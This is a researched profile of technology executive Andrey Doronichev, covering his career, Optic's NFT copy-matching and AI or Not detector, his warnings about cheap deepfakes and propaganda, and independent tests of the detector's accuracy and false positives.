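# Andrey Doronichev on deepfakes, AI-content detection and AI risks

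## From YouTube and Stadia to Optic

Andrey Doronichev is a Moscow-born technology executive in San Francisco. He worked at Google from 2007 to 2021, first on YouTube's phone apps and later on virtual reality and games, and co-founded the start-up Optic in 2022. In March 2023 Optic opened its website AI or Not to the public. The site is a detector, a program that estimates from the file alone whether AI made an image, video or recording. The spread of generative AI, software that produces new text, images, audio or video after training on large collections of examples, created demand for such a tool. The same software makes it easy to produce deepfakes, which are images, videos or recordings made or altered with AI so that they pass for real records of people or events.

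Doronichev talked to reporters about deepfakes mostly in 2023, while he was promoting AI or Not, a tool for detecting them. By the end of that year, someone else was running AI or Not and Optic was searching for drug molecules. His public views on synthetic media therefore come from a short period in a long career, most of which he had spent working on mobile video.

### Phones, video and Google

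In *Why AI is the key to democratising drug discovery* (2024), Doronichev says his first start-up, a video-sharing platform for mobile phones, dates from 2003, four years before the iPhone. The team had to build every layer of the technology itself, and only a few big media companies could afford the result. The Org's directory entry, *Andrey Doronichev*, also lists a job at the telecoms company Golden Telecom and a firm he co-founded, MFMSolutions, which provided text-message services to Russian financial companies. According to The New York Times' *Russian-Speaking Technologists Rebuild Their Lives in a San Francisco Home* (2022), the business he sold before leaving Russia in 2006 let people buy ringtones by text message. It is unclear whether these were all separate companies.

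He got into Google with a cold email, as he recounted on The Biotech Startups Podcast's *How I Turned Economic Chaos Into My Biggest Advantage* (2025), and joined its Dublin office. There he and a couple of engineers started YouTube's phone app. In Business of Biotech's *High-Throughput Discovery With Bioptic's Andrey Dobry* (Dobry is a nickname), he recalled that the Nokia version came first, then the Android version. The App Store version followed after he negotiated with Phil Schiller of Apple. The app later reached a billion users. In the 2024 article he concluded that something only large companies could pay for had become available to anyone with a phone. His warnings about fakes start from the same observation about falling costs, but the outcome he describes is much worse.

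At Google's headquarters he moved to virtual reality, including Cardboard, a cheap viewer that turns a phone into a headset, and then to Stadia, a service that streamed games from Google's data centres so that players needed no console. As Stadia's director of product management, he defended it in public. Palumbo, in *Google Says It’s Fine It Takes Time to Realize the ‘Big, Bold’*, reported on an interview in which Doronichev said that the vision would take time and that he was, if anything, more confident than before in the team's ability to "deliver and over-deliver". Harrison (2021), in *Focusing on Stadia’s future as a platform, and winding down SG&E*, announced the end of Stadia's in-house game studios in February 2021. Doronichev left that September, according to MMO Fallout's *Stadia Lost Director of Product Managment*, which cited his LinkedIn profile. He later said that the work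 had come to feel like inventing problems to solve. Google switched the service off in January 2023. At least one of his confident forecasts about a product he ran was therefore wrong, and he was again in charge of the product when he later talked about detectors.

By then Doronichev had a Russian-speaking following. The opposition politician Alexei Navalny (2019) had recommended his Instagram posts on how business works in Silicon Valley, and in April 2020 Doronichev appeared in a three-hour YouTube film by the journalist Yury Dud about Russian founders there. So many young entrepreneurs wrote to him afterwards that he and the investor Nikolai Davydov set up Mesto (Russian for "place"), a non-profit online community for Russian-speaking founders. It offered two-week accelerator courses, mentoring and online events. After about a year, Mesto had more than 20,000 members in 79 countries, according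 to *ロシアン・ルーツの海外起業家ネットワークはオンラインコミュニティへ* (2022) by JETRO, Japan's trade promotion agency.

### Optic and the copied NFTs

Optic was originally called Duplicat and had AI engineers on contract across Russia. After Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, Doronichev began moving them abroad and told The New York Times that he would cut ties with anyone who stayed. He also said he had taken no money from Russian investors. He told Business of Biotech that the war led him to found the company and raise capital much earlier than he otherwise would have, because talented engineers were fleeing and needed jobs.

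Sources disagree about when Optic was founded. ForkLog's *Optic's NFT-content-recognition project raises $11 million* gives 2021, citing The Block. But The Block corrected its article, *NFT fraud fighters Optic raise $11 million in seed funding round* (2022), within hours of publication, changing the date from March 2021 to March 2022. March 2022 is the better date for the company, though the contracts with engineers in Russia suggest that some of the work began earlier.

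The co-founders, Roman Doronin and Vlad Vinogradov, had previously founded EORA Data Lab, an AI studio. According to FinSMEs' *Optic Raises US$11M in Seed Financing* (2022), EORA designed its own neural networks for image retrieval, the task of finding pictures that resemble a given picture, and worked for clients such as PepsiCo, Nestlé and Yandex. Press reports also highlighted Doronichev's connection to Content ID, the YouTube system that compares uploads with a register of copyrighted works, but they differ on his role. CoinDesk's *AI-Based Startup Optic Raises $11M to Put the ‘NF’ in NFTs* (2022) reports that he led the mobile team while YouTube was building the system. VeradiVerdict's *NFT*, a newsletter by a partner at Pantera Capital, states that he worked on building it. CoinDesk's more modest account is safer, since Pantera had just invested in Optic.

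Optic announced an $11 million seed round on 20 July 2022, led by Kleiner Perkins and Pantera, with Greylock Partners and the NFT marketplace OpenSea among the other investors. Its first product addressed a weakness of NFTs. An NFT, or non-fungible token, is an entry on a blockchain (a shared public ledger) that points to a digital item, often a picture. Each entry is unique, but anyone can save a popular image and mint a new token for it. Traders call the result a copymint. Provenance is a checkable record of where a file came from and how it was changed. A blockchain provides this record for the token from the moment of minting, but doesn't show where the picture was before that.

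In February 2022, OpenSea said that more than 80% of the NFTs made with its free minting option were counterfeit or spam. It approached Optic for help, as crypto.news' *OpenSea integrates tool to fish out fake NFTs* reported, and became Optic's first and largest customer. Optic's software compared about 5 million new items a day with some 30 million items from 3,334 collections, though all the published figures on scale come from Optic or its backers. OpenSea's product director praised the accuracy of the matching but gave no test results, and OpenSea was by then both a client and a shareholder of Optic.

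### Matching a copy, and judging a picture that has no original

Comparing two files pixel by pixel catches only copies that have barely been altered. Mirroring a cartoon ape moves most of its pixels, and turning the background from blue to green changes the values of the background pixels. A person still sees the same ape, so the software needs a comparison method that tolerates those edits.

The standard solution is to have a neural network convert each picture into a vector, a list of perhaps several hundred numbers that serve as coordinates. Engineers train the network on pairs, rewarding it when a picture and its flipped, cropped or recoloured version end up close together and when unrelated pictures end up far apart. They then run every picture from the authentic collections through the network and store the vectors. When somebody mints a token, the network converts the new picture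 into a vector *q*, and the program looks for the stored vectors *v* that lie nearest. A common measure of nearness is the cosine of the angle between them:

similarity(*q*, *v*) = (*q* · *v*) / (|*q*| |*v*|)

The value is 1 when the two vectors point the same way and close to 0 when they have little in common. If the training has worked, the mirrored ape scores almost 1 against the original, and the program can return both the original and the score.

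Scale AI, which also built a copymint finder for OpenSea, has said that its system uses image models to produce vectors, a database to store them, a nearest-neighbour search in real time, and an hourly job to catch whatever the live check missed. Doronichev has described Optic's engine only in general terms, but it uses the same idea, a very fast similarity search over vectors. By Optic's own figures, checking every new item against every stored one would take 150 trillion comparisons a day, so a practical system has to organise its index so that each search covers only the items most likely to match.

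Optic reported the result as a percentage. Doronichev told CoinDesk that a score under 95% probably meant inspired or derivative art, not a counterfeit. Raising that threshold would let more doctored copies pass as homage, but lowering it would flag more homage as theft. No threshold can settle some cases, such as the artist Ryder Ripps's reissue of the well-known Bored Ape pictures as his own collection, which found a following. "Optic isn't an enforcement business," Doronichev said. The company left those decisions to others, and its tool showed the matches to OpenSea's moderators for review.

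In March 2023, a picture of Pope Francis in a white down jacket made AI fakes a topic of general conversation. It came from an image generator, so there was no original to find. A copy search would turn up genuine photographs of the Pope with moderate similarity scores. By the NFT product's logic, a moderate score counts in a picture's favour because it means the picture is not a copy. Matching becomes useful only once people have identified the fake and want to trace its reposts.

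A detector has to work from the file alone, looking for statistical traces that generators leave behind. According to Gizmodo, AI or Not returned a percentage for its confidence that an image was AI-generated, plus a guess at which model had made it. This percentage means something different from a match score. A detector can produce false positives, labeling real or human-made items as AI-generated, and false negatives, labeling AI-generated items as real or human-made. Copy matching also produces both kinds of error, but a moderator can check the result by comparing the two pictures, while a detector's user has no second picture to compare. Optic's work for OpenSea gave it engineers and machinery for screening images in bulk, but success at finding copies was no evidence that it could detect AI-generated images.

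### AI or Not, and the turn to drug discovery

The NFT business was in trouble before Optic announced its funding. ForkLog reported that trading on NFT marketplaces fell 74% from May to June 2022, to $1.04 billion. Doronichev told Business of Biotech that the art product had revenue and customers and was looking pretty good, but a chapter title in another interview with him, The Biotech Startups Podcast's *Why Drug Discovery Takes 15 Years* (2025), mentions Optic's "market collapse". The two accounts could describe different times.

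Optic looked for other uses for fast screening. It released AI or Not, a free tool that let anyone check a picture through its website or a Telegram bot, while people were still arguing about the AI-generated image of the Pope in a puffer jacket. Optic also ran a trial with banks that wanted to catch AI-generated driving licences uploaded by new customers. The third idea came from the TED conference in Vancouver, where Doronichev met Artem Cherkasov, a professor of drug discovery at the University of British Columbia. Cherkasov told him that chemists had once screened about 2 million compounds for a project and now had libraries of 40 billion, with no good way to search them.

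Doronichev presented all three ideas to David Thacker, a partner at Greylock, probably in mid-2023. He considered the first two sound and the third crazy. Thacker advised him to pursue the third because it was the one that made his eyes light up. Doronichev says he was shocked but came to agree, and in late 2023 he wrote to his investors that Optic was moving into biology. By his account, he left detection because he had found something he cared about more, not because it had failed.

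Decential's *AI or Not* reported that Anatoly Kvitnitsky, a Ukrainian-American former investor at AMEX Ventures, took over as chief executive of the detector AI or Not in October 2023. Kvitnitsky thought detection had bigger problems to solve than NFTs, and aimed the product at election and war misinformation and at identity checks for financial firms. Decential still called it Optic's tool, while Doronichev's 2025 interview treats it as a spinout. Kvitnitsky is responsible for the claims the company has made about the detector since that October.

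Optic's drug platform, Bioptic, began as an adaptation of the search engine from its NFT product. The first version encoded a molecule's activity, meaning which pocket of which protein it binds to, instead of what a picture looks like. A chemist could enter a known drug and search for molecules with similar activity but a different structure. Doronichev mentioned a cut-off for structural difference of Tanimoto similarity below 0.4, on a scale from 0 (no shared structural features) to 1 (all features shared). The team later added a model that starts from a protein's sequence rather than a known drug.

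He was still in that business in 2026. A press release from Optic (2025) names him as chief executive and describes AI agents that search patents, trial registries and financial filings for promising drug assets, alongside the models that look for molecules. In April 2026 he discussed automating competitive intelligence for drug companies on The Innovators & Investors Podcast, in the episode *Driving Efficiency in Biotech Research with Andrey Doronichev of BIOPTIC* (2026). His booking page, *Andrey Doronichev*, lists him as chief executive and founder of Optic and offers founders an hour of his advice for $1,200.

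## Cheap fakes, propaganda and the loss of trust

Doronichev gave his fullest public account of the danger in an interview, Decential's *Google's Product Director Turned Web3 Founder Andrey Doronichev Warns*. The article is undated, but it places Russia's invasion of Ukraine "last year", so it comes from 2023, when he was promoting AI or Not. His main concern was price. Skilled people had always been able to doctor a photograph, but he said that over the past year AI had made fakes cheap and allowed many more people to make them. He called the results "cheap fakes", meaning fakes cheap enough to make at scale. Other writers use the phrase for crude edits made without AI.

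### From free distribution to free content

The argument starts with distribution. Reaching a million people once took a newspaper, a broadcaster or a lot of money. YouTube and the social networks removed that requirement, and recommendation systems, which pick what each user sees next, came to determine which posts spread. But people still had to make the posts, which took time and limited how many different messages a campaign could send. Generative AI largely removes that limit. Doronichev said anyone could now "dream up anything in photo realistic quality" and instantly send it to all of humanity.

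He then applied this to propaganda. State-sponsored election meddling had needed troll farms, which paid people to post under false names and, he said, employed thousands. He thought AutoGPT could do the same work. This experimental program, released in spring 2023, gave a language model a goal and let it plan and carry out the steps in a loop, without a person prompting each one. Doronichev imagined hundreds of thousands of such agents writing adverts for narrow audiences and running the campaigns.

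Cheap labour of this kind would let campaigns target smaller groups. A troll farm that pays people to write has to concentrate on messages that work for large audiences. If an agent can write a new version for a few cents, a campaign can give a single town or profession its own story and drop the versions that nobody clicks on. Doronichev compared this with Cambridge Analytica, the consultancy that used data from millions of Facebook profiles to target political adverts. He said its playbook had been "democratized in the worst type of way".

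People who keep seeing convincing fakes and can't tell them from genuine pictures have reason to doubt the genuine ones too. "Soon enough, we won't believe anything we see online," Doronichev said. This can happen without any single fake succeeding. A government that fails to convince the public of a lie still gains if people stop believing the footage that exposes it.

### The experiences behind the warning

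Doronichev grew up in Moscow as the Soviet Union was collapsing. In The Biotech Startups Podcast's *How to Build a Startup When Everything is Against You* (2025), he remembered queuing outside for four hours in winter to buy butter, and the episode's notes also mention restricted information. According to Decential, he believed while at Google that the world would have no dark corners if anyone could distribute information. The Arab Spring, a wave of uprisings that began in late 2010 and was documented by protesters on social media, seemed to prove him right, but other people then used the same technology as a weapon.

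The invasion of Ukraine made this personal for Doronichev, who told Decential that he had seen propaganda and "completely false narratives" lead Russian society to support attacks on innocent people in their homes. He told Business of Biotech in late 2024 that some of Optic's leadership team had come to the United States as refugees from Ukraine, and that some of its partners were still working in Ukraine through bombing and power cuts.

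This experience is good evidence that propaganda can do enormous harm, but weaker evidence about AI. The Russian state didn't need generative AI to spread its case for the war. It did so mainly through television it controlled, while it blocked or closed independent media. Its advantage was control over distribution, which Doronichev had once expected the internet to end.

The war in Ukraine did produce a famous deepfake. On 16 March 2022, hackers put a video on the website of the television channel Ukraine 24 in which President Volodymyr Zelensky appeared to tell his soldiers to lay down their arms. The head fitted the body badly and the voice was wrong. Zelensky replied the same day with a real video, and the fake had little apparent effect. Russia kept using many other methods. *AI tools usage for disinformation in the war in Ukraine* (2024), by the Atlantic Council's disinformation research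 group DFRLab, lists doctored videos, false-flag operations and fake fact-checking services. It also states, as Doronichev does, that generative AI had made it easier to produce sophisticated fakes at scale.

Doronichev had a commercial reason to stress the danger. In the Decential interview he named dating apps and social networks as places that could use Optic's technology, and AI or Not's *Press about us* lists the interview. Some of his figures were sales talk, such as his claim to Decential that Optic detected "millions of fake digital items per second". Even one million a second would be 86 billion a day, while Optic's published figure was about 5 million new items a day, real and fake together.

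He had also invested in synthetic media. The New York Times, in *Another Side of the A.I. Boom* (2023), identified him as an investor in Reface, an app that swaps users' faces into video clips. Accounts of his motives also became less consistent over time. Decential wrote that he left big tech to authenticate information, but in the later Business of Biotech interview he described starting a small research team "with not very clear mandate" and trying its screening technology in one industry after another. His interests are a reason to check his argument against evidence from people who weren't selling a detector, though they don't make it wrong.

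### How much false material came from AI

In October 2023, the month that war broke out between Israel and Hamas, Poynter (2023), the American journalism institute, reported that generative AI had not been a major factor in the flood of misinformation about the war. The vast majority of the images and videos that fact-checkers had debunked were real but came from another place or time, such as Syria, Turkey or an earlier conflict in Gaza. Three weeks later, Tommaso Canetta of the European Digital Media Observatory said in DW's *Fact check* (2023) that there were some AI images, but not many compared with the old pictures people were sharing under false descriptions.

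Mike Caulfield, a misinformation researcher at the University of Washington, explained why. People film wars from every angle, so propagandists can misdescribe real footage and have little need to make anything new. "Cheap fakes" in the other sense were already almost free. Sam Gregory of the human rights group WITNESS suggested two further reasons to Poynter. Image generators restricted violent pictures, and their output still looked worse than real war footage with a false caption. Gregory's reasons depended on the technology of 2023, but Caulfield's applies however good the generators become.

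An article published the same week in the Harvard Kennedy School Misinformation Review raised a more general objection. Co-written by Felix Simon of Oxford, it called fears about AI misinformation "overblown" because people have limited attention and a larger supply of falsehoods doesn't create more demand for them. Simon told Poynter that he worried more about influential accounts promoting bad sources. If he is right, production was never the main constraint on misinformation, so making it cheaper to produce changes little.

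Doronichev later reasoned similarly about drug research. Clinical trials take up most of the time and money in developing a drug. In a comparison he repeated to Business of Biotech, speeding up the earlier stages is therefore like shortening a trip from San Francisco to London by getting a faster Uber to the airport. The cheap-fakes argument needs a reply to this point about bottlenecks, and he doesn't give one in the Decential interview.

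Hany Farid, a professor of digital forensics at Berkeley, told DW that he didn't think the number of AI fakes was what mattered, because two images that reach hundreds of millions of people can have a huge impact. Fakes could also end up in reputable publications without anyone planning to deceive. Adobe was selling stock images of the war that were labelled as AI-generated, and some websites republished them without the label. The European Parliament's research service used one to illustrate an article.

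By spring 2026 AI fakes were far more common. According to AFP's report *What's real anymore?* (Oman Observer, 2026), the news agency produced more than 500 debunks in multiple languages during that year's Middle East war, a rate it had never seen in such a crisis. Between a fifth and a quarter of them, or at least 100, involved AI. Researchers told AFP that both the volume and the realism were new, because advanced tools had become cheap and no longer produced old giveaways such as extra fingers.

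Doronichev was therefore right about the direction, though the surge in AI fakes came later than his tone in 2023 implied. Even in 2026, at least three quarters of what AFP debunked did not involve AI. The comparison with 2023 is rough, since Poynter and DW gave no percentage and the wars and fact-checkers differed. Debunks are also a skewed sample, because fact-checkers choose claims that are spreading and that they can disprove, and AFP reported that there were more fakes than they could check. A count of debunks also does not measure exposure, because a video with 12 million views and one with 12,000 may each get a single debunk.

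### Software in place of troll farms

Doronichev's claim about automated campaigns is harder to test. A campaign's influence depends on how many posts it makes, how many people see each one, and what share of those people change their minds or behaviour. AI clearly raises the number of posts. It is less clear whether AI raises the other two, because most reports on Russian operations are about production.

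Euromaidan Press, a Ukrainian outlet, traces a steady build-up. In mid-2024 the Ukrainian newsroom Texty investigated a network of 2,000 fake TikTok accounts campaigning against mobilisation. In November 2025 AFP documented AI videos of Ukrainian soldiers surrendering around the city of Pokrovsk. Euromaidan Press says that by 2026 the fakes were being produced on an industrial scale and had begun to use what the analysis firm LetsData calls "synthetic authoritative figures". These are invented members of trusted groups, whose statements carry more weight than an anonymous post.

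Sophie Williams-Dunning, a researcher at the defence think tank RUSI, pointed out in its *The AI videos supercharging Russia's online disinformation campaigns* (2026) that anonymous AI campaigns also give Moscow more plausible deniability, which makes them harder to counter. By contrast, Western governments could sanction the state broadcasters RT and Sputnik at the start of the invasion because everyone knew who ran them. Doronichev's argument is about cost and leaves out deniability.

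The Institute for Strategic Dialogue, a London think tank, found that one network of X accounts posting AI content about the 2026 Middle East war had collected more than a billion views, Oman Observer reported. An AI video of Dubai's Burj Khalifa collapsing, posted by one X account, had 10 million views after 20 hours and more than 12 million by the time users attached a correction a few hours later. A man linked to AI videos of crying Ukrainian soldiers told DW that he had no part in making them and that they "gain millions of views". In October 2023, Poynter cited a crude video of President Joe Biden announcing a military draft, which had about 675,000 views on TikTok, as an example of a widely seen deepfake.

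These figures weaken the claim that nobody has attention to spare for more fakes. Cheap AI content can reach an enormous audience when a platform's algorithm favours it. But a billion views doesn't mean a billion people, since one user can account for hundreds of them, and a view doesn't show that the viewer believed anything. Some viewers were surely laughing, as one of the war's viral hits was a spoof Iranian "Lego Movie" about Donald Trump.

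The billion views also don't match the campaign Doronichev expected, in which software agents would aim separate messages at small, vulnerable groups. The viral videos of 2026 worked like broadcasts, with one clip going to everybody. AFP doesn't say whether people or software ran the X network, and it stresses money, a motive Doronichev left out. X pays creators according to engagement, so a person with no political aim can profit from a video of a fake explosion. X announced that it would suspend creators from its revenue programme for 90 days if they posted unlabelled AI war videos, but the videos kept spreading.

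His technical premise has held up better. In 2023, AutoGPT often got stuck in loops. By 2026, Doronichev was publishing research on AI agents that search worldwide for promising drugs, in a paper called *Hunt Globally*. Agents that can research drug companies could do similar work for a propagandist. But people still argue about whether Cambridge Analytica's targeting changed many votes, and if it didn't, copying the method cheaply a hundred thousand times may not work either.

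### Disbelief in real pictures

In 2022 Zelensky could answer a fake video with a real one. When the Israeli prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, tried something similar in 2026, he made matters worse. A trick of the light in a genuine video had seemed to give him a sixth finger, and a post on X presenting this as proof that the video was AI-generated drew nearly five million views. Rumours spread that he was dead or wounded and that Israel was hiding it with a digital double. Netanyahu then posted a second video, filmed in a coffee shop, in which he held up both hands. Sceptics asked why his cup stayed full after a large sip. When he appeared in a third video with the American ambassador, they compared the shape of his ears with that in old photographs.

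In another case from AFP's report, users falsely accused The New York Times of publishing an AI image of a crowd in Tehran. When everyone knows that fakes exist, a politician can dismiss a genuine but embarrassing recording as AI. Researchers call this benefit to people with something to hide the liar's dividend. Gregory told Poynter in 2023 that he was already seeing false claims of this kind frequently. DW found one from that autumn that was based on a screenshot from AI or Not and had more than 20 million views.

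Constance de Saint Laurent, a professor at Maynooth University in Ireland, told AFP that the main problem was not that people believe disinformation but "that they see real news and they don't trust it anymore". Doronichev predicted much the same, and the events of 2026 support this part of his argument best.

They still fall short of proof. Many of the people who doubted Netanyahu's videos may have already disliked or distrusted him, and calling the videos AI-generated may just have been a new way to say so. Rumours about hidden deaths and body doubles are much older than generative AI. To isolate the effect of fakes, researchers would have to show them to one randomly chosen group and not to another, then ask both groups about the same true reports. AFP's evidence, which is viral posts and expert judgement, can show that this kind of disbelief exists, but not how common it is or how much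 of it AI caused.

Some loss of confidence in pictures is also reasonable. In a 2025 test by MWS AI, part of the Russian telecoms group MTS, 1,600 adults looked at ten photographs, four of them AI-generated. More than 60% could not tell the fakes from the real ones, and 81% took one of the fakes for genuine, according to the banking magazine *Bankovskoye Obozreniye* (2026). MWS AI is itself an AI business, and the magazine doesn't explain how the company scored the answers. But even if viewers can't tell the difference, when one video in twenty is fake they should be about 95% confident that a video picked at random is real, so believing nothing would be a serious mistake. More doubt makes sense for a shocking clip from an unknown account in the middle of a war, because people have the most reason to fake such clips.

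Thomas Nowotny, who leads an AI research group at the University of Sussex, told AFP that people should now treat photos, video and audio "on the same footing as hearsay". That outcome is less drastic than Doronichev's, because people already act on hearsay and weigh it by who is speaking. Even if pictures lose their special authority, readers can still rely on a newspaper with a good record, as long as trust in newspapers survives. The false accusation against The New York Times is worrying because it could weaken that trust.

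Some people may stop caring whether a picture is real. After a deadly strike on a school in the Iranian city of Minab on 28 February 2026, an official Iranian account posted an image of a child's bloodied backpack. AFP found it was very likely AI-generated, although the children's deaths were real. "Likely AI edited, but the meaning is real," one Reddit user wrote. Doronichev feared that people would want the truth but be unable to find it. This user seems to have recognised the fake and accepted it anyway, and a better detector would not have changed that.

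### Wider views on AI

Decential reports that Doronichev saw a "fundamental existential threat to humanity" in technology that falls into the wrong hands and turns neighbours against each other. In this account, the danger comes from people using the technology to manipulate others. The available sources do not show his view on AGI, meaning AI that matches people at most intellectual work, or on humans losing control of AI.

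Since leaving detection, he has talked about AI mostly as a way to find medicines, and much more hopefully. In late 2024 he told Business of Biotech that every pharmaceutical company would be "AI-first" within ten years. He reasoned that drug development means making decisions from vast amounts of data, and that AI will get better at this by orders of magnitude in a decade, while the human brain won't improve much. He expected the change to resemble the way retailers became online businesses. He was still making this case in April 2026 on The Innovators & Investors Podcast, in a discussion of why the next decade of drug discovery belongs to AI-native companies.

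The forecast runs to about 2034, so December 2026 is too early to judge it. It is also vague enough to come true without meaning much. In the same interview, Doronichev said every company already used AI, just as every company uses the internet, and he didn't say how much more a drug company must do to count as AI-first.

Doronichev estimated that the public database Optic first used for training held around 10 million data points on how molecules bind to proteins, against roughly a trillion tokens (fragments of text) for an early GPT model, a gap of about 100,000 times. He was convinced that even all the industry's private data combined would not be enough for a truly general model. He also warned that a molecule that binds to its target in a laboratory test "is not a drug", because living cells and bodies are far more complex, and that earlier AI drug companies had disappointed investors.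 In a more upbeat 2024 comment piece, he argued that moving as much of the work as possible onto computers was the best answer to Eroom's law, the observation that new drugs have become slower and more expensive to develop even as technology improves.

Doronichev has said less about jobs. He told Business of Biotech that he was building tools for scientists and had never set out to replace them. He also looked forward to models producing decisions that were "not even human-driven", and said he tried to run his own company with as few employees as possible.

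## How well AI or Not tells real from generated

While promoting AI or Not, Doronichev promised "an airport X-ray machine for digital content". He told Decential in 2023 that Optic could answer questions about "every media item on the Internet", such as whether a human or a machine made it and whether it was copyrighted, but AI or Not did much less than that.

The airport comparison shows that a detector's results need a further check. An airport scanner picks out bags for a guard to open, so a false alarm delays a traveller by a few minutes. Somebody who runs a news photograph through a detector usually has no way to check the result, and may simply post that the photograph is AI-generated.

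### How a detector reaches a verdict

Engineers gather two large collections of pictures and label the AI-generated ones 1 and the real ones 0. A neural network takes in a picture's pixels and returns a number between 0 and 1. During training, a program compares that number with the label and slightly adjusts the network's internal settings to shrink the error, going through both collections many times. The network learns whatever statistical differences separate the two collections, without being given a list of clues. Some of these differences may be accidents of how the engineers gathered the pictures.

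Many of the differences that help distinguish real images from generated ones are invisible to people. Doronichev mentioned variations in brightness and colour to Alcantara (2023) in *The Reason AI Has Trouble Spotting AI-Generated Images*. His successor, Anatoly Kvitnitsky, told Kertai (2025) in *5 Q’s with Anatoly Kvitnitsky, CEO of AI or Not* that the tool compares pixel patterns with those in photographs from real cameras, such as iPhones and Canons, and combines the results of several models. Optic's algorithm is unpublished, so outsiders can only test it on images and count its errors. The Decoder's *Optics AI or Not is free and can detect AI-generated images* and Ha, Passananti and colleagues (2024), in *Organic or Diffused*, both call it proprietary.

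The company picks a threshold *t* and flags a picture as AI-generated when its score *s* ≥ *t*. Lowering *t* catches more fakes but also flags more real pictures. On its website, AI or Not says it kept its default threshold because in most settings missing a fake is "a worse outcome than flagging a real image for review". That is sensible for a bank whose staff recheck every suspicious driving licence, but a picture flagged on social media may get no review.

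### The company's accuracy figures

In April 2023, Alcantara reported that the tool's accuracy had fallen from 95% to 88.9% when Midjourney updated its image generator. Optic then updated the detector to recognise the new images. Siwei Lyu, who studies deepfake detection at the University at Buffalo, said in CJR's *Do AI Detection Tools Work?* (2025) that detectors go out of date when their training data lacks the newest kinds of image.

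By late May 2023, the tool was claimed to catch 96% of AI-generated images, according to Gizmodo. That figure doesn't measure how often it mislabels real images, so a program that called every picture AI-generated would score 100%. Gizmodo also tested the tool on a fake picture of an explosion near the Pentagon. The picture had briefly moved the stock market and had been widely debunked, but the tool labeled it "generated by a human".

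By May 2026 the company claimed 98.9% accuracy on its website (Blachez, Rubinson and Chomnalez, 2026, *Leading AI Image Detection Tools Mislead Online Users*). It had calculated the figure itself, using a public academic data set of real and AI-generated images. Even an honest accuracy figure combines two error rates that matter to different people, and outside tests are more useful when they report the two separately.

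### Two early tests

Bellingcat's *Testing AI or Not* came out in September 2023, while Doronichev was still in charge. Bellingcat investigates wars and crimes using public material, much of it pictures from social media. AI or Not caught all 100 Midjourney images, including a copy of Holbein's *The Ambassadors*. Bellingcat said it also used 100 real images, but its listed categories add up to 110, so an overall score would be unreliable. Among these, the tool made no mistakes on 20 photographs by a contributor, 20 Renaissance paintings, or 30 stills from films, animations and video games, and it got 19 of 20 abstract paintings right.

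AI or Not wrongly flagged six of 20 photographs from a Canadian Geographic competition as AI-generated and could not decide on a seventh. The six were winners or honourable mentions. The competition pictures were generally very sharp, with striking colours and plenty of detail. The network may have learned to associate polish with AI because image generators also tend to produce polished, dramatic pictures, but Bellingcat could not establish the cause.

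Bellingcat then shrank ten of the Midjourney files from 1.2–2.2 megabytes to 300–500 kilobytes, much as a social network or messaging app might. AI or Not judged seven of them, all photorealistic, to be real. It still identified the other three, which were drawings and paintings, as AI-generated. Watermarks made no difference. This was a serious weakness for investigators, because they rarely get the original file.

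In a larger test, Ha and colleagues, a University of Chicago team working with a professional artist, collected 280 works from 53 human artists in seven styles and generated 350 matching images with five AI models. They counted scores below 40% as "human" and above 60% as "AI", and left out those in between, which were 4.29% of the results for Optic's AI or Not. AI or Not was 90.67% accurate overall. It missed only 1.15% of the AI images but wrongly flagged 24.47% of the human art. The rival detector Hive was 98.03% accurate, missing 3.17% of the AI images and wrongly flagging none of the human art.

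AI or Not's overall accuracy understated the risk to artists. More than half the test images were AI-generated, and the tool caught nearly all of those, but an artist submitting original work would have had a roughly one-in-four chance of being falsely accused.

Ha and colleagues also tried to hide the AI images from the detectors. Heavy JPEG compression had little effect, and AI or Not still caught 97.98% of them. Adding faint random noise to the pixels cut that share to 52.63%. Glaze, a tool that subtly alters artworks to stop AI models copying an artist's style, cut it to 58% at its highest setting. Adding noise takes almost no skill, so anyone trying to evade the detector could have done it.

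The two tests seem to contradict each other on compression. Chance is unlikely to explain the difference, because a tool that caught 98% of compressed images would almost never miss seven out of ten. The type of image probably matters, since Bellingcat's failures were all photorealistic and most of the Chicago images were not. But photographs were one of the seven styles in the Chicago test, so if AI or Not had missed every compressed photograph, it could have caught only about 86% of the full set rather than 98%.

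The two tests also processed their images differently. Ha and colleagues saved theirs at a JPEG quality of 15 on a scale that runs to 100, which discards a lot of detail. Bellingcat reported only the final file sizes, and may also have reduced the pictures' dimensions, which blends neighbouring pixels together. Ha and colleagues also tested a later version of the detector, which the company had refined since Bellingcat's test after an embarrassing mistake with a compressed photograph. GIJN, a network of investigative journalists, warned after tests in February 2024 that a detector might struggle with some manipulations at one time and excel at them later. An old result can therefore understate or overstate the current tool's accuracy.

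### How often a flag is right

The error rates alone don't tell a user how far to trust a flag. That also depends on how many of the pictures being checked are fake. If *p* is the share of AI images, *c* the share of those that the detector catches and *f* its false positive rate, then

share of flags that are right = *cp* / (*cp* + *f*(1 − *p*))

Suppose someone checks 10,000 images, of which 100 are AI-generated. With the 2024 rates, *c* is 0.9885 and *f* is 0.2447. The detector flags about 99 of the 100 AI-generated images, but also about 2,423 of the 9,900 real ones, so only about 4% of its flags are correct. If half of the 10,000 images were AI-generated, about 80% of its flags would be correct.

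These rates come from tests on art with an old version of the model, so they don't describe AI or Not in 2026, but the same arithmetic applies to any detector. Hive had no false positives in 280 tries, but a true false-positive rate of about 1% could also produce that result. At 1%, Hive would flag 99 real images and about 97 fakes in the first example, so about half its flags would be wrong.

By contrast, a verdict of "human" is quite reliable, as long as nobody has tried to fool the detector. In the first example, the detector clears about 7,478 images, and only one of them is fake. The added noise shows how quickly that reliability could disappear.

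People also tend to upload pictures that already look suspicious, which raises the share of fakes among the pictures checked and makes a flag more likely to be correct. But in a war they may upload a picture because they dislike what it shows, which isn't evidence that AI generated it.

### The photograph of a charred body

In the first days of the Israel-Hamas war, the Israeli government posted photographs of what it said were babies murdered and burned by Hamas. On the morning of 12 October 2023, the conservative American commentator Ben Shapiro shared one of them, which showed a charred body. That afternoon, according to 404 Media, Jackson Hinkle, a commentator with more than half a million followers, posted a screenshot of AI or Not labeling the image as AI-generated.

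A post with the screenshot drew more than 21 million views before it came down, according to The New York Times' *A.I. Muddies Israel-Hamas War in Unexpected Way* (2023). Several specialists concluded that AI was probably not involved. Hany Farid, the Berkeley forensics professor, found no sign of it, and in 404 Media's *AI Images Detectors Are Being Used to Discredit the Real Horrors* he called the detector's role a "second level of disinformation". The specialists were judging how the picture was made, and no image detector could determine whether it showed what the Israeli government said it showed.

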